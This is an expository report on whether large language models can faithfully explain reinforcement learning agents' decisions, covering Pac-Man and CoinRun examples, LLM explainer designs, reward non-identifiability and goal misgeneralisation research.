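# Can large language models reliably explain the behaviour of reinforcement learning agents?

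## Agents, policies and four ways an explanation can be right

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation. Engineers have applied it to games, manufacturing and healthcare. The agents often perform well but don't explain their actions, which makes them harder to supervise. In recent years researchers have therefore used large language models to examine what an agent did and give reasons for it in plain language. Whether to believe those reasons depends partly on what "correct" means, and it can mean at least four things.

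### The task and the policy

The standard model of an agent's task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts, and a reward, a number the agent receives after each move. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In Pac-Man, for example, the state is the maze with the positions of Pac-Man, the food pellets and four ghosts, and the actions are the directions of movement. Eating pellets earns points, and touching a ghost is fatal. In the simplified version that *Deep Reinforcement and InfoMax Learning* (2020) describes, the pellets start in fixed places, so the randomness comes from the ghosts, which switch partly at random between wandering, chasing and fleeing.

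A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. A good policy has to weigh a pellet now against a ghost later, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the exchange rate: a reward that arrives one step later counts only γ times as much. The action value Q(s,a) is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on:

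Q(s,a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁ is the reward for the next step, r₂ is the reward for the step after that, and E is the average over the possible random outcomes. The survey *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also describes an optimal version of Q, which assumes that the agent chooses the best possible actions afterwards.

Pac-Man is at a junction with a ghost coming from the right. The cell on the right holds a pellet worth 10 points, but if Pac-Man goes there, the ghost has a one-half probability of catching it on the next step, losing it 100 points. The nearest pellet on the left is two moves away, with no ghost nearby. If we count only the first two steps and set γ to 0.9, going left is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and going right is worth 10 + 0.9 × (0.5 × −100) = −35. An agent that picks the higher value turns left. Without the ghost, going right is worth 10 and going left is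 still worth 9, so the same agent turns right.

A table could hold these values for a tiny maze, but a video game has far too many states, so deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network to represent the policy. A common design, the deep Q-network, takes the screen's pixels as input and outputs an estimated Q-value for each action. The agent then takes the action with the highest value.

That output ranks the moves but does not show whether a ghost, a pellet or a habit put left first. Training adjusted the network's weights until the agent collected more reward, which did not require the network to represent "ghost" separately, let alone in a form a person could read. Gross and Spieker (2026) write in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking as an Oracle* that people cannot interpret the policy network's internal computations, so users often cannot tell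 why the agent made a particular choice.

### Reasons after the fact

A post hoc explainer gives reasons for a decision after another system has made it. The alternative is to build a policy that people can read from the start. In Gross and Spieker's set-up, the language model is given a description of the environment, a state and a question about that state, and it writes an answer. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, use only the states that the agent visited and the actions it took there, without access to the network or the reward function. A decision tree that copies the policy first selects which features of the state go into the prompt.

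From here on, the agent is a policy that does not work in language, and the explainer is a separate language model. A language model that explains its own decisions is a different case, because the same network produces both the decision and the explanation. For example, *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) trains models to disclose the factors that affected their answers. Findings about self-explanation may not apply to a separate explainer, and they are themselves unsettled. In *Why2Speak* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the agreement between a model's stated reasons and the correct labels from 0.378 to as much as 0.474, but this result does not show that the stated reasons reflected the model's internal reasoning.

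Explanations also differ in reach. A local explanation covers one action in one state, and a global one describes the agent's behaviour as a whole. In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues trained three Ms Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One received the game's usual reward, the increase in score. Another was rewarded only for eating power pills, which turn the ghosts blue and let Pac-Man eat them for a short time. The third lost an extra 100 whenever a ghost caught it. All three might turn left at the junction above, and a language model might explain each move with the same sentence, that Pac-Man turned left to avoid the ghost, but global descriptions of the three agents would have much less in common.

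Still, a local explanation that uses the word "avoid" also implies something about how the agent acts in other states. Readers told that Pac-Man turned left to avoid a ghost will expect it to avoid the next one too.

### One sentence, four questions

"Pac-Man turned left to avoid the ghost" sounds right to anyone who has played the game. The explanation is plausible, which *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines as being convincing regardless of whether the model was correct or the interpretation faithful. Plausibility is easy to achieve in Pac-Man. *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows two networks that chose different moves in the same state, with a ghost below Pac-Man, and describes both moves as reasonable because both networks had detected the ghost. A reason that fits both moves equally well does not explain why a network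 chose one of them.

As that case shows, people were writing such sentences before language models did. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 published claims about game-playing agents. The claims were based on saliency maps, which are heat maps of the screen regions that most affect a network's output. One was that a red ghost near the last pellet had caused Ms Pac-Man "to deviate to the right". Only 3 of the 46 came with an experiment, and this was not one of them. Such claims are hard to check partly because ground-truth explanations are rarely available, as *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) notes. Without one, a reader has to judge an explanation mostly by how it sounds.

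We can check whether left was safer by looking at the maze and the ghosts, without knowing anything about the agent. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), a thesis on models that answer questions about images, warns against confusing a correct argument for the task with an account of how the model reached its decision, since the two are independent. With the numbers given above, left was safer, so the sentence has environmental correctness. If Pac-Man had just eaten a power pill, contact with the ghost would earn 100 instead of losing 100. Right would then be worth 10 + 45 = 55, and there would be nothing to avoid. The sentence would be wrong about the danger, but it would sound as good as before to anyone who missed the colour of the ghosts.

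This mistake is easy to make. Zhang and colleagues' Pac-Man prompt includes a human expert's sample explanation, in which Pac-Man moves south because there is food that way and no ghost, which makes the path safe. In one version of the prompt, the accompanying observation marks the ghosts as scared, and Pac-Man gains reward by running into a scared ghost. The path would have been safe even with a ghost on it, so the absence of one does not explain why it was safe.

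Which move is "safer" also depends on whether we assume that Pac-Man plays perfectly afterwards or keeps playing as this agent does. Gross and Spieker assume perfect play, defining the danger of a state as the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state that any policy could achieve from there. An agent that plays badly in long corridors could face a greater risk on the left than that minimum.

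Even if left was safer by either measure, the sentence passes the test of behavioural fidelity only if the agent would have turned elsewhere without the ghost. It can fail this test even when the agent plays well. Suppose the first two cells on the left each hold a pellet. Left is now worth 10 + 9 = 19, and right is worth 10 even with no ghost in sight. The agent goes left with or without the ghost, so the sentence fails the test even though the ghost was there and was dangerous.

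In *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks* (2018), Annasamy and Sycara suspected that their trained Ms Pac-Man agent was memorising positions, so they placed an extra pellet right beside a route it had followed in training. The agent ignored the pellet and repeated its moves from training. "It goes where the food is" would have convinced most people who watched this agent play, and food does bring points, but that description did not predict what the agent did when food was added. The test used only a few hand-made states, so it is weak evidence about Pac-Man agents in general.

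Other agents do seem to respond to ghosts. *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares four deep Q-networks from different stages of training, which won 0%, 8%, 49% and 90% of 100 test matches. Even the moves of the agent that never won lined up with the ghosts' positions about as well as those of the better-trained agents, though not yet with the food. For that agent, "to avoid a ghost" may often have been a fair summary. The same sentence about the same game can thus be right for one agent and wrong for another, and readers can't tell which from the wording.

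The explanation has computational faithfulness if a representation of the ghost inside the network drove the choice. The previous test does not settle this. On a screen, a ghost covers the pellet behind it. Suppose a network only compares the number of visible pellets on the two sides and heads for the larger number. A ghost on the right hides a pellet, so the count on that side drops and the agent turns left. If the ghost is removed, the pellet reappears and the agent turns right. The explanation would pass this test, although the network has no representation of ghosts. Tests in corridors without pellets would expose this particular network, but not every such network, since two networks can behave alike and compute differently.

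The reverse can also happen in the maze with two pellets on the left. A representation of the ghost may push the agent's choice towards left while the pellets push it the same way, so deleting the ghost doesn't change the choice. An explanation that mentions the ghost is then at least partly right about the computation but wrong about what the agent would otherwise have done. So the four senses can't be ranked so that an explanation that is right in one sense is also right in every sense below it.

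A true explanation can also sound implausible. When Atrey and colleagues altered the score displayed on the screen in Amidar, a game much like Pac-Man, the agent collected less reward, typically because it died early. For an agent like this one, "It turned left because the score read 340" could be close to the truth, even though most readers would find it absurd.

Computational faithfulness is the hardest of the four to check, because nobody can observe the reasoning directly. The 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes existing tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out that an explanation is an approximation that loses information, so a determined critic will always find some input on which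 it fails. They call for measuring degrees of faithfulness rather than classifying explanations as faithful or unfaithful.

How much of this a user needs depends on what the explanation is for. Zhang and colleagues concede that no post hoc method guarantees an account of the actual decision process, but reply that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful. People get by with rough mental models of their pets. That seems right for someone who works next to a robot and has to guess its next move, since that person needs behavioural fidelity. It is less reassuring for someone who has to decide whether an agent will still avoid ghosts if the game draws them differently. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. In that case, a plausible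 but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind.

### What papers mean by "faithful"

The terms used in published papers obscure most of these differences. Jacovi and Goldberg complained in 2020 that the field had no standard terms, and it still has none. A single paper can use "faithful" in two senses. In *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, Admoni (2026) applies it to summaries that reflect how a reinforcement learning agent behaves, and a page later to explanations that stress the same features that drive a language model's decision.

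| Work | What has to match what | Name of that property here |
|---|---|---|
| Jacovi and Goldberg | Explanation and the model's true reasoning process | Computational faithfulness |
| Admoni, on reinforcement learning agents | Summary and the agent's actual behaviour | Behavioural fidelity |
| Admoni, on language models | Features in the explanation and features that drive the decision | Computational faithfulness |
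| Zhang and colleagues, on their decision tree | The tree's actions and the policy's actions | Behavioural fidelity |
| Zhang and colleagues, on "correctness" | Explanation and the facts in a reference explanation | Environmental correctness, mixed with facts about the agent's goal |
| Gross and Spieker | Answers and the exact properties of the environment under optimal play | Environmental correctness |

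The last row is the most likely to mislead. A perfect score on the test that Gross and Spieker propose would show that a language model can tell which moves are safe and which are best. It would not show why a particular agent made one of those moves, which is what most people would expect "a faithful explanation of the agent" to tell them.

From here on, "faithful" alone means computationally faithful. When a paper reports faithfulness but its experiment measured one of the other properties, this report uses the name of the property measured.

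## How language models are made to explain an agent

Programs that explain an agent in words are older than large language models. Hayes and Shah's 2017 system answered questions about a robot controller by filling in sentence templates, so it could give only the kinds of answer it had templates for. In 2019 Ehsan and colleagues collected commentary from people playing Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a busy road, and trained a neural network to produce similar sentences for an agent's moves. The network's wording was freer, but it had learned from people explaining their own play, not the agent's. Zhang and colleagues note that this approach also depends on a large collection of human-written explanations.

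A large language model can explain an agent without the templates or the collection. Kroeger and colleagues (2023) tried using language models to explain classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) applied them to agents. The language model starts with no information about the particular agent, so anything it gets right about that agent, other than by luck, must come from its input. Current designs differ mainly in this input, which also determines where mistakes can get in.

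### Logged states and actions

The simplest method is to give the language model a log of the states the agent visited and the actions it took, written as text, along with a description of the environment and a question. *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a language model in this role a policy interpreter. *Mental Modeling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models* (2024) relies on language models' ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt. *Translate Policy to Language* (2025) varies the task by leaving the decision out of the prompt so that the explainer can't just restate it, and *From Actions to Words* (2025) varies it by asking for a summary of the whole policy.

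Even turning a state into text takes some compromise. Zhang and colleagues used a search-and-rescue game with 20 rooms, in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic rescues victims. Describing one state in sentences took about 1,200 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so they coded each room as five digits, each 1 or 0, which cut the total to 440. The digits show, in order, whether the room has been explored and whether it contains a victim, rubble, the engineer or the medic, so [1, 1, 0, 0, 0] is an explored room that contains only a victim.

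The language model's output can also reflect wrong assumptions about the game. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reversed the game's north and south, and the language model treated rubble as blocking movement, although it doesn't in this game. Zhang and colleagues added corrections to the prompt, which they could do only because they knew the rules and noticed the errors.

A gap in the log is harder to fix. Suppose the engineer steps east, where there is both an unexplored room and a room with rubble. The move fits either goal, so unless other moves in the log show which goal the engineer has, the language model has to guess. No later step checks the answer against the agent, so a wrong guess reaches the user. The next sections cover how often the model guesses the usual goal instead of this agent's.

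### A path through a surrogate tree

To narrow down the guess, Zhang and colleagues first train a decision tree to copy the agent. The tree is a surrogate: it picks an action through a series of yes-or-no tests that a person can read. They look for the tree π̂ that minimises

π̂ = argmin over π in Π of E[L(s\*, a\*, π)]

where Π is the set of permitted trees, s\* is a state that the agent visits, a\* is the agent's action there, and L is a penalty for disagreement. They leave L general. If we set it to 0 when the tree picks the agent's action and 1 when it doesn't, the expected loss is simply the share of states in which the two differ.

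A tree that has only seen the agent's own games has a weakness. Say the agent always leaves a certain corridor before the ghosts close in. If the tree misses that turn once, it ends up in a position that none of its training examples cover, and it will probably make another mistake there. The imitation-learning algorithm DAgger deals with this as follows:

1. Let the agent play, and record its states and actions.
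2. Fit a tree to the recorded data.
3. Let the tree play, and collect the states that it reaches.
4. Record what the agent would have done in those states.
5. Add these examples to the data, fit a new tree and repeat.

Step 4 requires a working copy of the agent, not just a log of past games, because someone has to run the agent's policy in states that the tree specifies and see what it does. *ReShap* (November 2026) trains its surrogates on states that the policy visits and compares decision trees with linear and logistic regression. It does not use a language model, though its trees could in principle supply paths to one.

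For each move that needs explaining, a program follows the tree from the top to an action and writes down the tests on the way. One of Zhang and colleagues' Pac-Man paths is short enough to give in full:

food north? no → food west? no → food south? yes → wall west? no → wall east? yes → ghost south? no → wall north? no → ghost west? no → **move south**

A template turns each test into a sentence. The prompt has four parts: the rules of the game, a note on what the path means, three worked examples with explanations by a human expert, and the new path with its action. Shortened and reworded, a prompt for this path would be:

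> Explain briefly why Pac-Man made this move. The observations cover walls, food and ghosts in each compass direction and whether the ghosts are frightened. Pac-Man may play imperfectly.
>
> *[Three worked examples]*
>
> Features: Food lies to the south but not to the north or west. There is a wall to the east and none to the west or north. No ghost is to the south or west.
>
> Action: Pac-Man moves south.
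>
> Explanation:

The expert's explanation for this path, the one about food and a safe route, uses two of the eight tests. The path has no test for whether the ghosts are frightened, so it gives the language model no information about whether a ghost to the south would have been dangerous or edible.

The most obvious error is a tree that picks a different action from the agent's. The system detects this and gives no explanation in such cases. The trees matched the agent's action 77.9% of the time in Pac-Man, 75.0% in BabyAI, where an agent has to reach a red ball, and between 82.9% and 100% in search and rescue. At the Pac-Man rate, more than one move in five would go unexplained. Those may well be the moves people most want explained, since a simple set of rules gets them wrong. Zhang and colleagues used hand-written programs as the agents in these tests so that they would know the true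 goals, and the figures for trained networks could be different.

A tree passes this check if it picks the same action as the agent, even if it does so on a different basis. In the previous section's maze with two pellets on the left, the agent goes left with or without the ghost. A tree could still reach "left" through a test for the ghost. Because the actions match, the system would go on to explain the move, and the prompt would mention the ghost.

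The wording of the prompt then makes the mistake harder to notice. In the search-and-rescue version, the prompt describes the features on the path as "directly related to why the agent chose its action". That is true of the tree, but the prompt presents it to the language model as a fact about the agent, when it is only a hypothesis.

The language model also has to infer a purpose from the tests. One search-and-rescue path has 32 tests, and the expert's sample explanation relies mainly on one of them, that there is rubble two rooms to the east. No later step checks that selection. Follow-up questions are riskier. *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) lets users ask what would have happened if some feature had been different, but changing a feature can send the state down a branch of the tree that is not in the prompt. Running the tree again on the changed state would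 at least show what the tree would do.

### The output of other explanation tools

A language model can run existing tools to analyse the agent and then put their results into words. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for a controller of four connected water tanks. The controller is a neural network that sets the voltages of the two pumps supplying the tanks, and it has to keep the two lower tanks at target levels. Each pump affects both levels, so correcting one level can upset the other.

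Five language-model agents, all GPT-4.1 with different instructions, divide the work. The coordinator reads the user's question and chooses a tool and its settings. If the tool needs new code, the coder writes it, the evaluator judges whether it does what the user wanted, and the debugger turns any error into advice for the coder. The explainer writes the answer from the results.

To answer questions about which measurements mattered, the coordinator calls DeepSHAP, which divides the difference between the network's output and its average output among the inputs. In a network with one linear layer, an input's share is its weight times its distance from its own average, so a weight of 2 and a reading 0.3 above average give a share of 0.6. For deeper networks, DeepSHAP uses the chain rule to combine multipliers like this weight layer by layer.

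For questions about what the agent is trying to achieve, the system splits the action value into parts:

Q(s,a) = E[Σₖ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ,ₖ]

Here t indexes time steps and k indexes the components of the reward, which are the errors in the two lower tanks and a penalty for abrupt voltage changes. The coder rewrites the reward function to return these components separately, and a simulator supplies the future states. In one example, most of the expected penalty just after the action came from the second tank's error, and the explainer concluded that the agent was prioritising that tank.

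The remaining tools simulate an alternative. A user can ask about fixed voltages, about a different rule, such as an on-off controller that the coder writes as a program, or about a different style of control. For the last of these, the coordinator turns a word like "conservative" into a number α:

newₜ = newₜ₋₁ + α(oldₜ − newₜ₋₁)

If the voltage was 4 and the agent raised it to 6, a "conservative" α of 0.3 gives 4.6 and an "aggressive" α of 1.5 gives 7. "Conservative" could mean any α between 0 and 1, so the answer partly depends on a number the user never chose.

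Kim and colleagues tested the coordinator on a set of 90 questions, repeated ten times. It chose the right type of tool 97.5% of the time with a few labelled examples in its prompt and 96.6% without them. Their introduction gives 96.7%, which matches neither figure. The smallest model tested, GPT-4.1-nano, scored 88.7% and 85.0% respectively. GPT-4.1 also extracted the settings correctly every time. They then made ten requests for new control rules, repeated the set seven times and allowed up to ten attempts per request. With the debugger, the system needed fewer attempts and failed less often.

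These results show that the system usually runs the analysis the user asked for. As evidence that the explainer describes the output correctly, Kim and colleagues offer only their own reading of sample answers.

Almost all the checking happens before the explainer starts, and the evaluator and debugger deal with code. The published pseudocode calls the evaluator only after at least one failed run, so a program that runs the first time but does the wrong thing would go unchecked. This may be a mistake, since the accompanying text suggests that the evaluator is involved whenever the coder writes a policy. The evaluator's instructions also mention only control policies, not the rewritten reward function. A program could test that function by checking that its components add up to the original reward.

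When a tool has an error, the resulting explanation still looks normal to the user. Kim and colleagues report in their supplement that they corrected a mistake in their DeepSHAP code, and that the new values and explanations differ slightly from those in the main text. They say their conclusions stand. But the language model had explained the faulty values, and no step in the system could have caught the mistake.

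The explainer can also give a wrong answer when the results it is given are correct. In one example, a tank's level at first moved away from its target, and the user asked whether the opposite control would prevent this. Kim and colleagues interpreted the simulation as showing that the opposite control helped that tank immediately but caused the same problem in the second tank. The explainer's answer, in their supplement, omitted this benefit and said that the opposite control amplified the problem and destabilised both tanks.

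A more basic problem with simulated alternatives, such as the on-off controller, is that they can show that the agent's choice was better, but not that the agent made it for that reason. Finding that out requires a test like removing the ghost from the maze.

*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes AXIS, a system in which a language model runs experiments in a simulator to explain an agent's behaviour. In the paper's example, a user asks why a car changed lanes. The language model can have the simulator add or remove a car, change what a car does, or report what a car was doing at a given time. When it removes the car ahead, the first car stays in its lane, so the language model concludes that the lane change was a response to the car ahead. After several such rounds, it writes a final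 explanation.

Later experiments can therefore contradict a wrong guess from an early round, which can't happen in the designs above. But the final explanation is not tested in the simulator, and the language model may never request the experiment that would disprove it. The simulator also has to imitate the agent's policy well, or the results will apply to a different agent. The cars in the tests planned their routes by search, so the results are limited evidence about trained networks.

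### Facts from a model checker

A model checker calculates exact probabilities from a formal model of the environment, such as the chance that a robot's battery will run out. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Enhancing RL Safety with Counterfactual LLM Reasoning*, used one both before and after the language model. In their 2026 paper, by contrast, the exact results are kept out of the prompt and used to check the language model's answers. The agent in the 2024 study was a cleaning robot that has to manage its battery and avoid collisions. Gross and Spieker trained its policy with deep Q-learning and kept the environment private so that it could not have been in the language model's training data.

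A program takes the policy and the MDP and, in each state, keeps only the action the policy picks. This leaves a chain of states with no choices. The model checker Storm calculates the probability of an unsafe event in this chain. The program then finds every state where the policy's action leads directly to such an event.

For each of these states, GPT-4 Turbo receives a description of the environment, the state, the action and a prompt asking what went wrong. In the published example, the robot moves on from a room that has a dirt level of 3 and is not blocked. The language model replies that the robot has left a dirty room that nobody is taking care of, and suggests cleaning it instead. The program then changes the policy to take the suggested action in that state, rebuilds the chain and runs Storm again.

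Gross and Spieker compared this with simply taking the network's second-favourite action. They also tried giving the language model the environment as formal code instead of a description in English. The probabilities of each unsafe event were:

| Unsafe event | Original policy | Second-favourite action | Language model, English | Language model, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running out of energy | 0.603 | 0.660 | 0.406 | 0.422 |
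| Charging wrongly | 0.018 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Changing rooms wrongly | 0.023 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Idling wrongly | 0.023 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.050 |

The language model with the English description did clearly better than the simple rule only on the energy problem. The wording of the description also made a large difference. The general description lowered the probability by 0.197, and one written specifically for the energy problem lowered it by a further 0.141, to 0.265.

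The second run of Storm is the strongest check in any of these designs, but it tests only the suggested actions, not the explanations. It caught the bad advice on idling in the last column, where the repair more than doubled the risk, but it would not catch a false explanation for a good action. Gross and Spieker read the first 44 explanations for the energy problem and counted one as correct if the explanation and the action both made sense, a judgement they admit may be subjective. About a quarter failed, even though the repair cut the risk by a third in the same case.

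The question can also be misleading. The method only repairs mistakes that the robot can still avoid one step before the unsafe event. If the robot made the fatal mistake ten steps earlier, the prompt is still about the last action, even though that action was not what went wrong. Even a correct answer only explains why the action was bad and doesn't explain why the network chose it.

### The policy's own weights

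In November 2026 researchers began giving language models the policy network itself as text. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) traces the idea to a 2 November blog post from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which Takehi and colleagues had the language model GPT-6 Astra read and write the weights of small networks. The model correctly named the game that each of four policies had learned to play.

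Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5 and new networks. Each Atari policy had 13,586 weights, printed so that each line showed what one input fed into. Claude identified three of the four games, with 14 correct answers in 20 attempts, and recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained. On simpler control tasks, however, 47 of its 56 answers named the standard task with the same numbers of inputs and outputs as the network, which it could have done without reading the weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion on another test and describes what the model did as local arithmetic plus prior expectations.

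Naming the game also falls far short of explaining a particular move. If the language model misread the weights, nobody would notice unless they acted on its reading. When Kundu had Claude edit a policy that never got a car up a hill, the policy's success rate rose from 0% to 100%. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) applies a model checker to policies whose weights a language model has written. As with the cleaning robot, though, these checks show whether the new policy works, not whether the language model understood the old one.

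Network size is another obstacle. The Atari weights took about 36,000 tokens in the most compact format that kept three decimals. At that rate, the connections between the four hidden layers of Gross and Spieker's cleaning policy alone would take about 2 million tokens. Kundu loaded the weights of some larger networks into a Python session, where Claude could examine them with code.

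## What an agent's behaviour can establish about its reasons

Most of the designs above give the language model a record of what the agent did, or something calculated from such a record, and ask for the agent's reasons. A short argument suggests that no record of this kind is enough, however long it is and however capable the language model:

1. The explainer's evidence about the agent consists of states and actions.
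2. Agents with different goals, or with networks that compute differently, can take the same actions in the same states.
3. If two such agents produce the same record, the explainer gets the same input for both. Apart from chance variation, it will give both the same reasons, so it will be wrong about at least one of them.
4. The record therefore doesn't settle which reason is the true one, and the language model has to fill the gap with what it expects of agents in general.

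The premise about evidence is true of explainers that read logs or a surrogate tree, since the tree only summarises states and actions. It is not true of TalkToAgent's attribution tool, which uses the network itself, or of a prompt that contains the weights. The premise that different agents can behave alike needs more support, because if it held only in contrived cases, the argument would be correct but not very worrying.

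### Two goals in one corridor

A corridor has five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a coin in cell 5. An agent starts in one of the other cells and steps left or right until it reaches the coin, which ends the game. Suppose one agent seeks the coin and another always steps right. Both step right in cells 1 to 4, so their records are identical, and more games would not tell them apart.

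A language model asked why either agent stepped right would probably mention the coin, since coins in games are usually there to collect. That answer would be true of only one of the two agents. Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-4 do something similar in a search-and-rescue task. When an engineer's move fitted both exploring and rescuing, GPT-4 tended to assume the engineer was rescuing.

The two agents behave differently only when the coin is to the agent's left, so to tell them apart, someone has to move the coin there. With the coin in cell 3 and the agent in cell 1, both agents still step right, and the one that ignores the coin runs into it by accident. The agent and the coin can occupy different cells in 20 ways, and the coin is on the left in 10 of them. So if we picked arrangements at random and counted coins, the agent that ignores the coin would still collect it half the time.

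### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Reinforcement learning expresses goals as rewards, so the closest formal version of the problem is inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out a reward function from observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. There are many such rewards, a problem they call degeneracy. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal.

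Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats other policies by the widest margin. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the subject, describes a penalty they added to favour rewards that are non-zero in only a few states. Rules like these pick a convenient reward, which may not be the one the agent learned from.

More data does not remove the problem. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that some ambiguity remains even with infinite data, and they work out how much for several kinds of data. Part of it comes from potential shaping, a known way to change the rewards without changing the best policy:

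R₂(s,a,s′) = R₁(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the state after the action, and Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each state, provided it assigns 0 to states where the game ends. Over a whole game, the added terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which the agent can't influence.

In the corridor, let R₁ pay 1 for reaching the coin and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9. Set Φ to 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 in cells 1 to 4, and to 0 in cell 5. Under the new reward, some steps are worth:

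- from cell 3 to cell 4: 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0
- from cell 4 to the coin: 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0
- from cell 3 back to cell 2: 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171

The other steps to the right also earn a reward of 0, and the other steps to the left are also penalised. The new reward function therefore gives nothing for reaching the coin and penalises going left, but the best policy is still to go right. "It wants the coin" and "it dislikes going left" both fit the agent's behaviour, even if we know exactly what it does in every cell of this corridor.

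We can infer even less about the reward in states that the agent never visits. Skalse and colleagues show that if we have only an optimal agent's games to go on, the reward in states it could not have reached can be anything. These include every state with the coin in cell 2. In states it could have reached but didn't, the only limit is that the reward can't be high enough to have made going there the better choice.

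These theorems cover agents that play optimally or deviate from optimal play in a few specified ways, and a trained network usually fits neither description exactly. A reward is also not quite a reason, since a network may choose good moves without representing any reward. Still, the results show that in a single environment many goals normally fit the same behaviour, as in the corridor.

### Identical behaviour from different networks

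The argument also covers agents that have the same goal but compute their moves differently. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained 100 neural networks to drive a taxi that has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. The networks all learned by imitating the same optimal policy, and their training differed only in the random seed. A model checker then computed everywhere each taxi could go and with what probability. Of the 100 networks, 82 behaved exactly the same.

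Gross and colleagues next ranked the ten features of the state by how strongly a small change in each would affect a network's output. The rankings differed among the 82 networks. In the examples they print, every network responds most to a flag that marks the end of the game, but the second-ranked feature is the fuel level for some and the taxi's position for others. An explainer that works from logs would have to give the same explanation for all 82.

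Rankings of this kind are only a rough guide to what a network computes, so on their own they would be modest evidence. Gross and colleagues got a more telling result when they took five policies that behaved identically with five jobs and raised the number to seven. The policies' probabilities of finishing were then 0, 1, 0, 0.176 and 0.94. They had differed all along in ways that would matter to a user, and no number of five-job games would have revealed it. However, these networks learned by imitation, and agents that learn by trial and error might differ more or less.

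### The CoinRun agents

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment close to the corridor one, with agents that did learn by trial and error. CoinRun is a platform game in which the player starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else scores. They trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Then they put the coin in random reachable places.

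The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation: the agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues something other than the reward it was trained on. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and got the same result.

Counting coins understates the failure, because an agent on its way to somewhere else will still run into many coins, as in the corridor, and can look as if it is trying to get them but isn't very good at it. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. *CoinRun* suggests that the trained agent's small lead may come just from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck.

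"Ignores the coin" may be slightly too strong, though. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would run past it, and their trained agents did so somewhat less often.

An explainer given only games from the training levels could not have inferred any of this. Adding the reward function to the prompt would probably have made a wrong answer more likely, because the reward really was for the coin and would have been good evidence for that answer.

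Variety in training did help. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for it. Shah and colleagues found that spreading the coin over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. Levels like these also make the log more informative, because an agent running past a coin in one of them is evidence against "it seeks the coin". So the argument is weakest for agents that face varied situations, provided the log includes situations where the candidate goals would lead to different behaviour.

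### What each kind of access can settle

| Access to the agent | A claim it can settle | A claim it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A log of past games | It went right in every recorded level | It would go right if the coin were behind it |
| Freedom to run the policy in chosen states | It goes right even when the coin is behind it | Nothing inside the network represents the coin |
| The network's weights | Changing a given part of the network changes the move | What that part represents, until someone works it out |

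A log of an agent's behaviour can at least refute explanations. One step to the left in the corridor would count against both "it seeks the coin" and "it goes right". A log can also indicate whether the agent is pursuing any goal, which must be true for any explanation containing "in order to" to hold. Langosco and colleagues tested this on a grid by comparing the probability that a path came from an agent heading for some square with the probability that it came from a simple device reacting to whatever was in front of it. The probability of a goal-directed agent was 0.9999 for paths that led reliably to the wrong square, and 0.0674 for paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorised route. The paths were scripted rather than produced by trained networks, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

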